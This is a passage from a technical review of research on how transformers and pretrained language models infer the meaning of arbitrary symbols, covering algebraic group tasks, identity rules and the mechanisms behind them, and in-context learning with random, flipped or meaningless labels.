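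The 16 dimensions match the 16 letters. Small classifiers trained to detect whether one letter belonged to the group were right 91 to 96 percent of the time for that letter and no better than chance for any other. The model seems to keep a separate record of whether each letter belongs. It can reassign meanings freely within an alphabet it knows, but it would have no such record for a seventeenth letter, and the collapse of untrained embeddings that Lazić and colleagues describe would add to the difficulty.

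Even the known letters were not entirely interchangeable. The classifier for whether the letter a had been ruled out scored lowest of the 16, at 77 percent compared with 81 to 87 percent for the rest. Todd and colleagues suggest this is because they never made a the identity during training.

### The order in which the skills appear

The model learns in stages, and their order stayed the same when the researchers changed the random starting weights or the model's size. It first learns where the equals signs and commas go. Next it learns which letters belong to the same group, and spreads its predictions almost evenly among them. At about the same time, it starts raising the scores of both letters in a query. This gives about 50 percent accuracy on identity queries, as expected if the model picks one of the two letters at random.

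Copying develops suddenly, first for exact facts and then for reversed ones. Identity recognition and cancellation then improve together, more gradually, and association develops last. Todd and colleagues suspect that identity recognition and cancellation develop in parallel because both require lowering the score of a letter the model would otherwise choose.

More varied sequences sped up this process. Models trained on sequences that mixed as many groups as would fit had a higher training loss than models trained on one group per sequence, but they answered more held-out queries correctly and reached that level sooner. A sequence from one group repeats itself more often, so a model can predict more of it by copying alone. The benefit resembles the effect of diverse symbols in the theory of template tasks, although here the number of groups in each sequence changes while the alphabet stays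 the same.

### What networks do when symbols keep their meaning

Most earlier experiments of this kind gave each symbol one meaning throughout training. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), a typical example, uses the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network trains on 40 percent of the 14,400 entries in the table of combinations and has to predict the other 8,640. The test pairs are new, but all their elements appeared in training. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026), the transformer's input is only two elements and a token for the equals sign. All the network's information about an element must therefore be in its weights, whereas Todd and colleagues supply about 1,000 tokens of evidence with every query.

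For addition on a clock, networks with fixed symbols often discover trigonometry. Todd and colleagues compare their result with *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda and colleagues took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned such addition. The solution places each number n of a p-hour clock at an angle

θₙ = 2πwn/p,

where w is a whole number, and stores the cosine and sine of the angle in the embedding. The network can then combine two numbers with the identity

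cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

and a similar one for the sine. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which is highest when c is the correct sum. On a 12-hour clock with w = 1, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Their sum is 420 degrees, or 60 after a full turn, and that is the position of 2. Neighbouring answers get similar scores, so the network uses several values of w, whose scores all peak together only at the right answer. Because it builds numbers out of waves of different frequencies, researchers call this a Fourier solution.

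The Fourier solution to clock arithmetic requires "9" to have the same angle every time. If 9 is written as g in one sequence and c in the next, no embedding of g can store a useful angle. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), which Todd and colleagues also discuss, shows the importance of embeddings. Zhong and Andreas left a transformer's internal weights at their random starting values and trained only the vectors that represent tokens, and the network still learned Fourier solutions.

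Nanda and colleagues found that their network, trained on symbols with fixed meanings, first memorized the training entries, then built the Fourier solution, and finally discarded the memorized answers. When letters change meaning between sequences, a fact memorized from one is no use in the next. The model's early shortcut is instead to copy from the prompt, and it keeps this ability after learning others.

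In *Learning to Grok* (2024), He, Doshi and colleagues changed the hidden coefficients of an arithmetic rule from one sequence to another but kept the numbers' usual meanings. The model had to infer the rule from its prompt, and according to Todd and colleagues, it still arranged the numbers in circles. In-context learning therefore doesn't rule out geometric representations. The likelier reason for their absence in models trained on letters is that the letters have no stable meaning, although this inference comes from comparing separately designed models, not from a controlled experiment. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a two-layer transformer that does modular addition when some of the operands are variables whose values the prompt supplies. The model has to look up what each variable stands for in that prompt and then calculate with numbers whose meanings are fixed.

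### Operation tables given to pretrained models

Tests of large pretrained models usually state the rule and ask the model to apply it, which is easier than working out a table from scattered facts. *KOR-Bench* (2024), for instance, defines new operators by adapting familiar mathematical ones. In *Semantic Deception* (2025), each prompt gives a dictionary that maps digits and operators to invented symbols, then an addition problem written in those symbols. A model can translate the problem back into digits and use the arithmetic it already knows.

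*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) uses a task closer to the algebra task. Models were given truth tables, which are operation tables for a set of two elements, true and false. Four of the nine operators were standard, and four were less common logical functions with invented names, such as DREM, which is true when its two inputs agree. The ninth, ZENT, had the same table as XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true, so the two differed only in name. The models had to evaluate chains of one to ten operations, with 50 problems for each operator and length.

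| Model | XOR, 2 operations | ZENT, 2 operations | XOR, 5 operations | ZENT, 5 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 82% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 88% | 98% | 96% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

Rao and colleagues conclude from the results at five operations that an unfamiliar name alone doesn't stop a model from reasoning. At other lengths, the name does seem to affect scores. At two operations, QwQ-32B scored 24 points lower with ZENT than with XOR. GPT-4o scored 20 points higher with ZENT, because with XOR it answered in a single token, without writing out steps, and was often wrong.

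In another comparison, with seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100 percent on XOR and 82 percent on ZENT. The written reasoning shows that the drop came from how the model reported its answer. In all nine failures, it worked through the chain correctly, reached "True" at the last step, and then answered "False". When the prompt told it to name the relevant row of the truth table at every step, it made no errors. A tester who saw only the two scores might wrongly conclude that the model had memorized XOR and couldn't apply an unfamiliar table.

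Unfamiliar functions caused a different problem for Llama. With eight or nine operations, it scored about 94 percent on the standard operators and 66 percent on the uncommon ones, while its score on ZENT stayed above 90 percent. So Llama had difficulty with the functions themselves rather than with new names. Some of the uncommon functions may be harder because two of the four give different results when their inputs are swapped, compared with one of the four standard operators. Prior knowledge also interfered. All 14 of Claude's errors on DREM with two operations matched the answers AND would give, even though the correct table was in the prompt.

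These models date from 2024 and 2025. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests newer ones on long combinations under familiar rules. Each problem lists thousands of updates to a set of variables, and the model must give the final values. Claude Opus 5.5, two versions of GPT-6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well when each update set a variable to a stated value. When updates added to a variable's current value or swapped two variables, accuracy fell to chance as the input grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Combinations of swaps form a group, so the swap problems involve composing group elements in far longer chains than in the algebra experiment.

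The same benchmark presents identical sequences in six formats, and open models' scores depended heavily on the format. On the easiest problems, small models scored almost perfectly when the text looked like an existing long-context test, but near chance when it described spreadsheet cells. The algebra can't explain the difference, since it was the same in every format.

### From a small model to large ones

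The algebra model shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to infer what symbols do from the relations among them, with no help from their embeddings. This evidence is unusually strong because the researchers generated all the training data and so know what the model could have memorized. A large language model's training text may cover group theory, but it does not include millions of short exercises with a new alphabet each time. The small model's success shows what the architecture can do after suitable training, but not whether ordinary text provides that training.

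Failures are even harder to generalize to other models. In the experiments of Todd and colleagues, a model with 128 numbers per token reached 13 percent on held-out queries, one with 256 reached 61 percent, and those with 512 or more reached at least 95 percent. Someone who had tried only the narrowest model might have concluded that transformers can't do the task. The weak result on association is limited in a similar way, because the small model must answer immediately after the equals sign, whereas a large reasoning model can write down xg=f, then fh=z, and use each result in the next step.

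A large model can also use methods that the small one could not. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews evidence that pretrained models add using wave-like number representations and collections of narrow rules, and that they fail systematically when someone permutes the digits or replaces them with new symbols. These models' tokens usually have stable meanings, so training rewards methods that use those meanings. A model that does worse when the symbols change may have solved ordinary problems with such a method, without memorizing any answers.

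Renaming symbols can also be harmless in a small model trained from random weights, because the model starts with no meaning attached to any symbol. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a transformer of about 180,000 weights that had to apply pairs of operators it had never seen together. Replacing the usual operator symbols with arbitrary letters made little difference to its accuracy, as one would expect. The same reason doesn't apply to a large pretrained model, which has already seen the usual symbols and the letters used in different ways.

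That history also complicates the search for mechanisms because, as Todd and colleagues note, a token's internal state in a pretrained model mixes information from the prompt with information the model had already learned. Their results still suggest what to look for in larger models, such as heads that copy an answer by its position in a matching fact, or that lower the score of a letter the facts have ruled out. Other researchers have already found what they call symbol abstraction heads in pretrained models. These heads represent a token by its role in a pattern.

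## How models represent identity rules over arbitrary tokens

Researchers found these heads with a task that uses identity rules, which depend only on which items in a sequence are the same. In an ABA sequence the third item repeats the first, and in an ABB sequence it repeats the second, whatever the items are.

The task comes from developmental psychology. In 1999, Gary Marcus and three colleagues played seven-month-old infants about two minutes of synthetic speech. Some infants heard ABA sentences, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and the others heard ABB sentences, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na". All of them then heard sentences with new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", from a speaker behind a flashing light. Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer at the light when the sentence broke the pattern they had heard before. On average, the infants looked for 9.0 seconds when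 a sentence broke the pattern and 6.3 seconds when it kept it.

Every test word was new, so the infants couldn't have relied on which words usually follow which. A second experiment ruled out the possibility that they relied on sequences of consonant types. A third compared ABB with AAB, which both contain a doubled word, and all 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants learn rules about variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". They also tested a simple recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and adjusts the weights for each word separately. It couldn't tell the two kinds of test sentence apart, which they took as evidence that networks need built-in operations on symbols.

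Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, traced the failure to the form of the input. They agree that a network can't extend the rule to new items if each input number stands for one particular item or property, as in a one-hot code. But their own networks, which received each item as a random vector or a vector shaped by training on other tasks, did learn to produce ABA sequences with new items. They allowed no overlap between the training and test vocabularies because, they argue, a network might otherwise do well by memorizing quirks of the training items and learning an approximation of the rule that works only for them.

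### Three steps inside Llama 3

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the mechanism in Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. Each prompt had two complete examples and an unfinished third, such as "lamp^coin^lamp", "frog^desk^frog" and "moss^bell^", each on its own line. The words were random English tokens from the model's vocabulary, and no two examples in a prompt shared a word. Llama completed 95 percent of 2,000 prompts correctly. Choosing at random between the two words in the unfinished example would give 50 percent.

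Three groups of attention heads do most of the work:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, act at the last word of each complete example. At the second "lamp", they attend to the first "lamp". They pass on mainly where in the example the match was, and much less about the word itself. This marks the last word as an A.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last word of each complete example, where the mark is A both times, and predict that an A comes next.
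3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, attend to the word that has the role of A in the unfinished example, and raise the score of "moss".

Language models also have ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. These heads can't complete the third example, because "moss" and "bell" occur nowhere earlier in the prompt. Yang and colleagues scored every head in the model on both kinds of behaviour, and the two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.13.

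### Separating a word's role from its identity

The evidence for the three steps comes mainly from activation patching between carefully matched prompts. One pair looks like this:

| | First prompt (ABA) | Second prompt (ABB) |
|---|---|---|
| First example | lamp coin lamp | coin lamp lamp |
| Second example | frog desk frog | desk frog frog |
| Unfinished example | moss bell | bell moss |
| Correct answer | moss | moss |

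Both prompts have the same correct answer, and each complete example ends in the same word in both. Only the roles differ. The final "lamp" is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. Suppose a researcher copies a head's output at that position from the second prompt into the first. If the output carries only the identity of the word, nothing should change, because the word is "lamp" in both. If it carries the role, the model should treat the first prompt as ABB and answer "bell", which is wrong for both original prompts. A shift towards "bell" is therefore good evidence that the head represents the role.

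A second pair of prompts separates the retrieved word from the prediction that an A comes next. Both prompts follow ABA and contain the same complete examples, but the first ends in "moss bell" and the second in "bell moss". Copying the retrieved word from the second prompt into the first changes the answer from "moss" to "bell", while copying only the prediction changes nothing because an A comes next in both.

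For each head, Yang and colleagues measured how much patching raised the score of "bell" relative to "moss". With the first pair, patching had an effect in the early layers at the last word of each complete example, and in the middle layers at the end of the prompt. With the second pair, the effect was in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. A fairly small number of heads accounted for the effect in each case. The averages cover only 20 prompts, all of which Llama had answered correctly, so they don't explain why it fails on the 5 percent of prompts it gets wrong.

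The model's representation of a role still depends partly on the word that fills it. Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads across prompts and found them similar mainly when the role was the same, but also somewhat when the word was the same. They suggest that this dependence on the word may help explain why a model's reasoning can depend on the content of a problem. If so, consistently renaming the words in a problem could change a model's score even if the model does use variables.

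To test whether the model depends on these heads, they switched them off one after another, starting with those that had the largest patching effect. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero for all three groups. As a control, they switched off the heads with the smallest effect in the same layers, and the probability fell as far only after they had switched off almost every head in the model.

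This is strong evidence that Llama relies on the heads, though they may not be specialized for identity rules. The scores of the symbolic induction heads correlate at 0.82 with those of heads known to produce function vectors, which are internal summaries of the task shown by a prompt's examples. The middle step therefore seems to be a general mechanism for in-context learning that works with variables when the task requires them.

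### Measuring an abstract rule by switching it

Patching a finished model can't reveal what in its training produced the heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), Melody Zixuan Li and Taylor Webb trained networks from scratch on a shorter version of the task. Each five-token input contains a complete example and the first two tokens of another. After "lamp coin lamp moss bell" the answer is "moss", and after "lamp coin coin moss bell" it is "bell". Their standard model is a transformer with 12 layers and about 90 million weights.

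In such a model, Li and Webb found three heads that behave like Llama's symbol abstraction heads, but they did not find the other two groups. The small model stores the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of its internal activity, then rotates them according to the rule so that the right word ends up in the part that determines the output. Small classifiers, trained under one rule and tested under the other, perfectly identified a word's role in the first five layers and the correct answer in the last five. The results on training data therefore bear more on how a model infers a rule than on how Llama applies one.

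To measure how abstract a model's representation of the rule is, Li and Webb try to switch it. They run the model on 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. In every layer, they average the activity at the third token, where the two rules first differ. Call the averages m(ABA) and m(ABB). On a new ABA prompt, they replace the activity z at that position with

z − m(ABA) + m(ABB)

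in all layers at once, and they do the reverse for an ABB prompt. The tokens stay the same. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires. A high flip rate means that one fixed change works for tokens that played no part in the averages, so the model must encode the rule in much the same way whatever the tokens are. A low rate is harder to interpret, because a model might store the rule at another position or in a form that an average doesn't capture.

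| What varied | Least diverse training | More diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of tokens that fill only one role | Near 0% with all tokens | 98% with none |

The first row is the least informative because its models, trained on very few examples, got those examples right but new ones wrong, so they had no general solution. With 100 tokens and two rules, however, the models answered new prompts correctly and still had a flip rate of only 5 percent.

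Some arithmetic suggests how that is possible. A vocabulary of 100 tokens allows 100 × 99 × 2 = 19,800 examples, so two million training prompts contain each one about 100 times. A model could memorize which are ABA and which are ABB without comparing tokens. With 500 tokens, each example appears about four times, and with 10,000 tokens, most of the 200 million possible examples never appear. Comparing the tokens then becomes the practical way to reach a low training loss.

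In the row on rules, both the number of rules and their length change. The ten rules are patterns of five tokens, such as ABABA and ABCCC, while the two rules used for comparison have three tokens. Longer patterns also allow many more possible examples, so the rise from 5 to 95 percent may not come from the number of rules alone.

### A change of strategy late in training

The low flip rates for small vocabularies were measured when accuracy first reached 95 percent. When Li and Webb kept training well beyond that point, the flip rate rose sharply while accuracy stayed high. Accuracy alone would not have revealed that the models first found a solution based on simple token statistics and later replaced it with one that encodes the rule abstractly.

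Model size also mattered. With 50 tokens, the standard transformer had a flip rate of zero when its accuracy converged, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A transformer with two layers and half a million weights had a flip rate of 96 percent when its accuracy converged. Li and Webb infer that the smaller model lacks the capacity for the statistical solution. A larger model can therefore be more prone to a shortcut on the same data, at least for a while.

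### When each token always plays the same part

The last row of the table describes the most direct test of a shortcut. Suppose that "fig" and "oak" occur in training only as A, and "rug" and "jar" only as B. In "fig rug fig oak jar", the third word is enough to identify the rule, since "fig" can't be a B. A model can then learn to repeat the first word of the unfinished example when the third word is from the "fig" group, and the second word when it is from the "rug" group, without checking whether any two words match.

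Li and Webb trained models in which this was true of none, some or all of the tokens. Even when it was true of all of them, accuracy was nearly perfect on new prompts that kept the same roles. When the researchers reversed the roles, models with 100 tokens and two rules failed. An ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed this failure. On "rug fig rug jar oak", the shortcut above gives "oak", but the correct answer is "jar".

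Models with large vocabularies passed the reversed test, which Li and Webb take as a sign that models learn a real rule from diverse data. But the reversal wouldn't expose a model that used the shortcut of answering with whichever word of the unfinished example belongs to the same group as the third word. In "rug fig rug jar oak", this shortcut gives the correct answer, "jar". Taking both words of an example from one group would distinguish the shortcut from the rule. The failures with small vocabularies are therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than the successes with large ones are of an abstract rule.

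The 98 percent flip rate in these runs is also not directly comparable with the 5 percent for a vocabulary of 100, because the runs on fixed roles used vocabularies of various sizes and five million training prompts instead of two million.

A second task gave a similar but weaker pattern. After a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model must answer "tall", which requires tracking which attribute belongs to which name. Li and Webb used arbitrary tokens and tried to switch the model's record of which pair the question was about. The flip rate was 100 percent when tokens could fill either role and 44 percent when each was always a name or always an attribute. It was 23 percent with a vocabulary of five tokens and near 100 percent with larger vocabularies.

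### Fully connected networks and the impossibility proofs

Li and Webb also tested which parts of the transformer matter by removing features that seem useful for handling symbols, one at a time, with a vocabulary of 10,000. The flip rate stayed at 100 percent when each position had its own weights outside the attention heads, and when each layer used a single set of weights for the three roles a token plays in attention. It averaged about 90 percent when a small network replaced the dot product heads use to compare tokens.

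The researchers then removed attention. A fully connected network that received the embeddings of all the tokens side by side reached a flip rate of 100 percent in all five runs. It took about 40,000 steps to reach its best accuracy, twice as many as the transformer. This network has no separate activity for each position, so the researchers had to apply the change to its entire internal state. One fixed change switches the rule, but the experiment doesn't identify any part that corresponds to an abstraction head.

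This seems to contradict the proofs by Tupper and Shahriari and by Boix-Adserà and colleagues that fully connected networks can't extend identity rules to new symbols. The conflict largely disappears because the proofs concern tokens that never occur in training, while Li and Webb draw their training and test prompts from the same vocabulary, so only the combinations are new.

In the rule about two-letter words, for example, exchanging Y and Z in the second position changes training data that include YY, so the symmetry argument no longer applies. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2020) makes the general point that fewer such exchanges leave the training data unchanged as the data become richer.

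The encoding also differs, since Li and Webb's network uses the same embedding table for tokens in every position. Tong and Pehlevan encoded symbols as random vectors, and their fully connected networks succeeded on unseen symbols. They note that these vectors are equivalent to one-hot codes passed through a fixed embedding table.

It is not known whether Li and Webb's network could also handle unseen tokens. It would have to output these tokens as well as judge them, and the standard transformers tested by Lazić and colleagues failed to output them. The finding that a specialized architecture is unnecessary therefore applies, so far, only to new combinations of familiar tokens, which most renamed benchmarks also use.

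### Earlier work on data and forgetting

The idea that training data determine whether a model uses memory or inference predates these experiments. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label, with an unlabelled character at the end. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorize the label or look for it earlier in the sequence. The researchers tested in-context learning with characters the model had never seen, randomly assigning them the labels 0 and 1. They tested memory with familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence.

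In-context learning increased when the same character tended to appear several times in a sequence, as a rare word does in a document. It also increased when the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800, and when one character could have different labels in different sequences. Each of these changes made memorization less useful, and memory for labels got worse as in-context learning improved.

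A model could both memorize characters and learn new ones from context if some characters were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues made the frequency of the xth most common character proportional to 1/x^α. When α was 0, all characters were equally common and the model only learned in context. When α was large, it memorized the common characters and lost the ability to learn in context. When α was 1, roughly the value for words in natural languages, it memorized the ten most common characters and could still learn new ones from context.

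Later work changed two of the lessons from this study. One was that architecture matters, since recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance on the in-context test. Li and Webb's fully connected network shows that attention isn't necessary for every task of this type, although their inputs are much shorter and the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

The other lesson was that language-like data produce in-context learning that extends to new items. Chan's new characters were still pictures, and a vision network converted them into vectors that could resemble those of familiar characters. Anand and colleagues tested what happens when a token's embedding contains no information. They call in-context learning "conditional" if it works with the trained embeddings and "structural" if it still works after random embeddings replace them. In a modified version of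 Chan's task, conditional in-context learning lasted throughout training, while structural in-context learning appeared early and then vanished, as it had in BERT. The structural form also faded in Pythia-1.4B, which, like current language models, predicts the next token.

Li and Webb's abstract representation instead appears late and stays, but the two results concern different tokens. Li and Webb test familiar tokens, which usually have no fixed role, so the embeddings have little to store. In Anand's artificial task, most tokens are always nouns or always adjectives, and the model gradually comes to rely on their embeddings instead of context. Anand and colleagues also found that an in-context solution developed only when at least some tokens could be either. Similarly, Li and Webb's small-vocabulary models failed when every token kept to one role.

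Anand and colleagues then looked for ways to keep the structural ability. A penalty on large weights, which earlier work had used to preserve in-context learning, did not help with random embeddings. Resetting all the embeddings every 1,000 steps helped, but it also prevented the model from memorizing anything about individual tokens. When they stopped the resets after an initial period, the model memorized common tokens and used context for rare and unseen ones.

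One method for further training an already trained model replaces about 10 percent of the tokens in each batch with random embeddings and restores the original embedding table after every step. After 2,000 of these steps on Wikipedia text, GPT-2 large was much better at completing a simple syllogism about an unseen token. The same number of ordinary training steps on the same text left its accuracy low.

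## Replacing or reversing the answer labels

In many experiments on pretrained models, the problem stays in plain English and only the answer labels change. A prompt about the sentiment of film reviews can take four forms:

| Review in the prompt | Correct labels | Random labels | Flipped labels | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy from start to finish" | positive | negative | negative | foo |
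| "I wanted my money back" | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| "The whole cast is superb" | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| "Dull and far too long" | negative | positive | positive | bar |

An unlabelled review follows, such as "A dreadful script". Suppose two models both judge sentiment perfectly. One ignores which label goes with which review and answers from what "positive" and "negative" mean in English. The other treats every label as an arbitrary mark and learns its use from the examples. If half the test reviews are favourable and the tester scores each answer against the review's true sentiment, the expected scores are:

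| The model relies on | Correct labels | Random labels | Flipped labels | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The examples alone | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Correct labels can't distinguish the two models. Random labels keep the meaning of the words but remove the information in the pairing, and meaningless labels do the opposite. Flipped labels keep both but put them in conflict, so the score depends on which influence is stronger. A model might learn "foo" and "bar" easily and still fail with flipped labels because it also has strong associations with "positive". Meaningless labels avoid this conflict, so they measure how well a model learns when the label words give no guidance.

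Neither test removes the model's knowledge of sentiment. In principle, one labelled example is enough to show it which group is "foo".

### Random labels and task recognition

In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones barely lowered accuracy. This suggested that models use the examples mainly to identify the task, then perform it from prior knowledge. Most of the experiments used 16 examples and models with up to 13 billion parameters.

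Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tested a wider range and gave names to two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the inputs and the set of labels. A model that does only this gives an answer y to a new input x with probability

p(y | x, pairs) = p(y | x, inputs, labels).

In task recognition, the inputs and labels are treated as separate lists, so it makes no difference which label belongs to which input. In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from the input-label pairs. Pan and colleagues measured task recognition with random labels and task learning with abstract labels, such as digits.

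The experiments used 16 classification datasets and three families of models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly the same whatever the model's size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with both size and examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. Min's result therefore holds best for small models and few examples, and random labels reduce accuracy more as scale grows.

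The comparison is flawed because the prompts with abstract labels also left out the wording that described the task, so a small model's low score on them reflects both changes. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might connect the abstract labels to a concept it learned in training, which would be an advanced form of task recognition.

Models still learn from random labels which words count as answers. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights short descriptions of cats and dogs. When all eight examples were labeled "cat", the models got at most 12 percent of the dog descriptions right, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the labels were balanced. In another test, each example was labeled with one of the nonsense strings *foo*, *bar*, *vex*, *nit* and *orb*, regardless of the animal. Four models gave those five strings 42 to 67 percent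 of the total probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2 percent.

Liu concludes that models treat the labels they see as the full list of allowed answers. The nonsense labels carried no information about the animals, so the result shows that models adopt new labels, but not that they learn what the labels stand for. A model that answers "cat" after eight "cat" labels may also be making a reasonable guess that the answer never changes.

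### Checking that a label is empty

Pan and colleagues found that even "0" was associated with "negative". If 0 always stood for unfavourable reviews, this association would help the model, and the score would overstate what it had learned from the examples. The association would hurt the model if 0 always stood for favourable reviews. They therefore matched digits to classes at random for every prompt, which balances the help and the harm across the test, although the association can still affect individual answers.

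Some labels are harder for a model to use than others, even when none has a meaning relevant to the task. Digits and letters gave consistently higher scores than symbols such as "@" and "#", perhaps because digits and letters are more common in training data. Replacing the labels can therefore lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of the task.

How often labels appear also affects whether a model answers with one. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) tested prompts with four examples, each with a different label. Qwen3-4B answered with one of the labels on only 10 percent of these prompts, and Llama 3.2 3B on 67 percent. Both models have an internal signal for whether any label has occurred twice, and strengthening it makes them more likely to retrieve a label. A test with one example per label may therefore fail to trigger an ability that the model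 has.

### Model size and the strength of the prior

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiments on flipped labels in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. They tested five model families on seven tasks, usually with 16 examples per class, and flipped a growing share of the labels. The accuracy of small models hardly changed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent accuracy with correct labels to 22.5 percent with every label flipped, and Google's PaLM fell as low as 31 percent. Scores far below 50 percent mean that the models followed the examples over the labels' usual meaning, and the researchers concluded that this ability emerges with scale.

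Size can't be the whole explanation. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion weights, but its accuracy only fell to chance when the labels were flipped. Wei, Wei and colleagues count all GPT-3 models as "small" because they behave alike, which makes the conclusion partly circular. OpenAI had also not published the size of text-davinci-002. The PaLM models are better evidence about the effect of size because they had the same training data and differed only in size.

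Small models lost more accuracy than large ones when the labels were replaced with "foo" and "bar". The size needed to beat chance depended on the task. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance with 8 or 62 billion parameters and well above it with 540 billion. On several easier tasks, including sentiment classification, even small models could beat chance.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, helped models learn from meaningless labels but made them worse at following flipped ones. With meaningless labels, the instruction-tuned version of the smallest PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the original. When the labels were flipped, the original PaLM models could score clearly below chance, which indicates that they were following the flipped labels, but the instruction-tuned models never did. The tuning improved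 learning from examples, but it increased reliance on the words' usual meanings even more.

Gao and Gao measured the two influences separately. They gave models 12 labelled sentences, for example about animals or food, once with the natural labels and once with the same two words exchanged. They took the logarithm of the probability of the label that the examples call for and subtracted that of the other label. A result of 2 means that the model finds the first label about seven times as likely. If R is the influence of the examples and P that of the words' meaning, then

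natural labels: R + P
flipped labels: R − P.

Half the sum of the two results gives R, and half the difference gives P. In the Qwen3 family, the averages were:

| Weights | Natural labels | Flipped labels | R (examples) | P (word meaning) | "foo" and "bar" type labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.87 |
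| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 1.62 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 2.43 |

Word meaning influenced larger models more, but the influence of the examples grew faster with size, so larger models followed flipped labels better. A model can learn a lot from the examples and still score near zero in the flipped column. The model with 4 billion weights barely preferred the flipped answer, yet its R was 2.87.

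In every row, R is also larger than the result for meaningless labels. Gao and Gao found that many more attention heads help retrieve a word such as "animal" than help retrieve an arbitrary token. So when accuracy falls after a switch to "foo" and "bar", part of the loss may come from the difficulty of producing unfamiliar labels rather than from the missing meaning.

Instruction tuning multiplied both influences in the 4-billion-weight model by about 2.5. The ratio of P to R rose from 0.88 to 0.92, a much smaller change than in PaLM.

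### An override rate that is always zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reached a much stronger conclusion, that small models can't learn flipped labels from a few examples at all. The study used eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. It covered eight tasks: two on sentiment, two on whether one sentence follows from another, two on paraphrases, one on hate speech and one on news topics. Each prompt had one, two, four or eight examples in total, with either correct or flipped labels. In tasks with three or four labels, flipping moved each label one place along a cycle.

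The study uses three measures of alignment:

- Truth alignment is ordinary accuracy, the share of answers that match the true label.
- Prior alignment is the share that match the model's own answer when it sees no examples.
- Prompt alignment is the share that match the label the examples call for.

The main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task. With y* as the true label and φ(y*) as the flipped one, the rate is

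P(answer = y* and answer = φ(y*)).

Flipping always changes the label, so no answer can satisfy both conditions. If a review is favourable and the examples call for "NEG", the answer would have to be both "POS" and "NEG". Every model therefore scores zero by definition, even one that follows the flipped examples perfectly, so the score provides no information about the models.

The study's accuracy figures are informative, though. On a task with two labels, every answer that is wrong by the true label is right by the flipped one. These are the results for SST-2, a set of short film reviews:

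| Model | Correct labels, 8 examples | Flipped labels, 1 example | Flipped labels, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 78.5% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 92.3% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 76.1% | 55.8% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8% | 87.3% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 90.1% | 63.0% |
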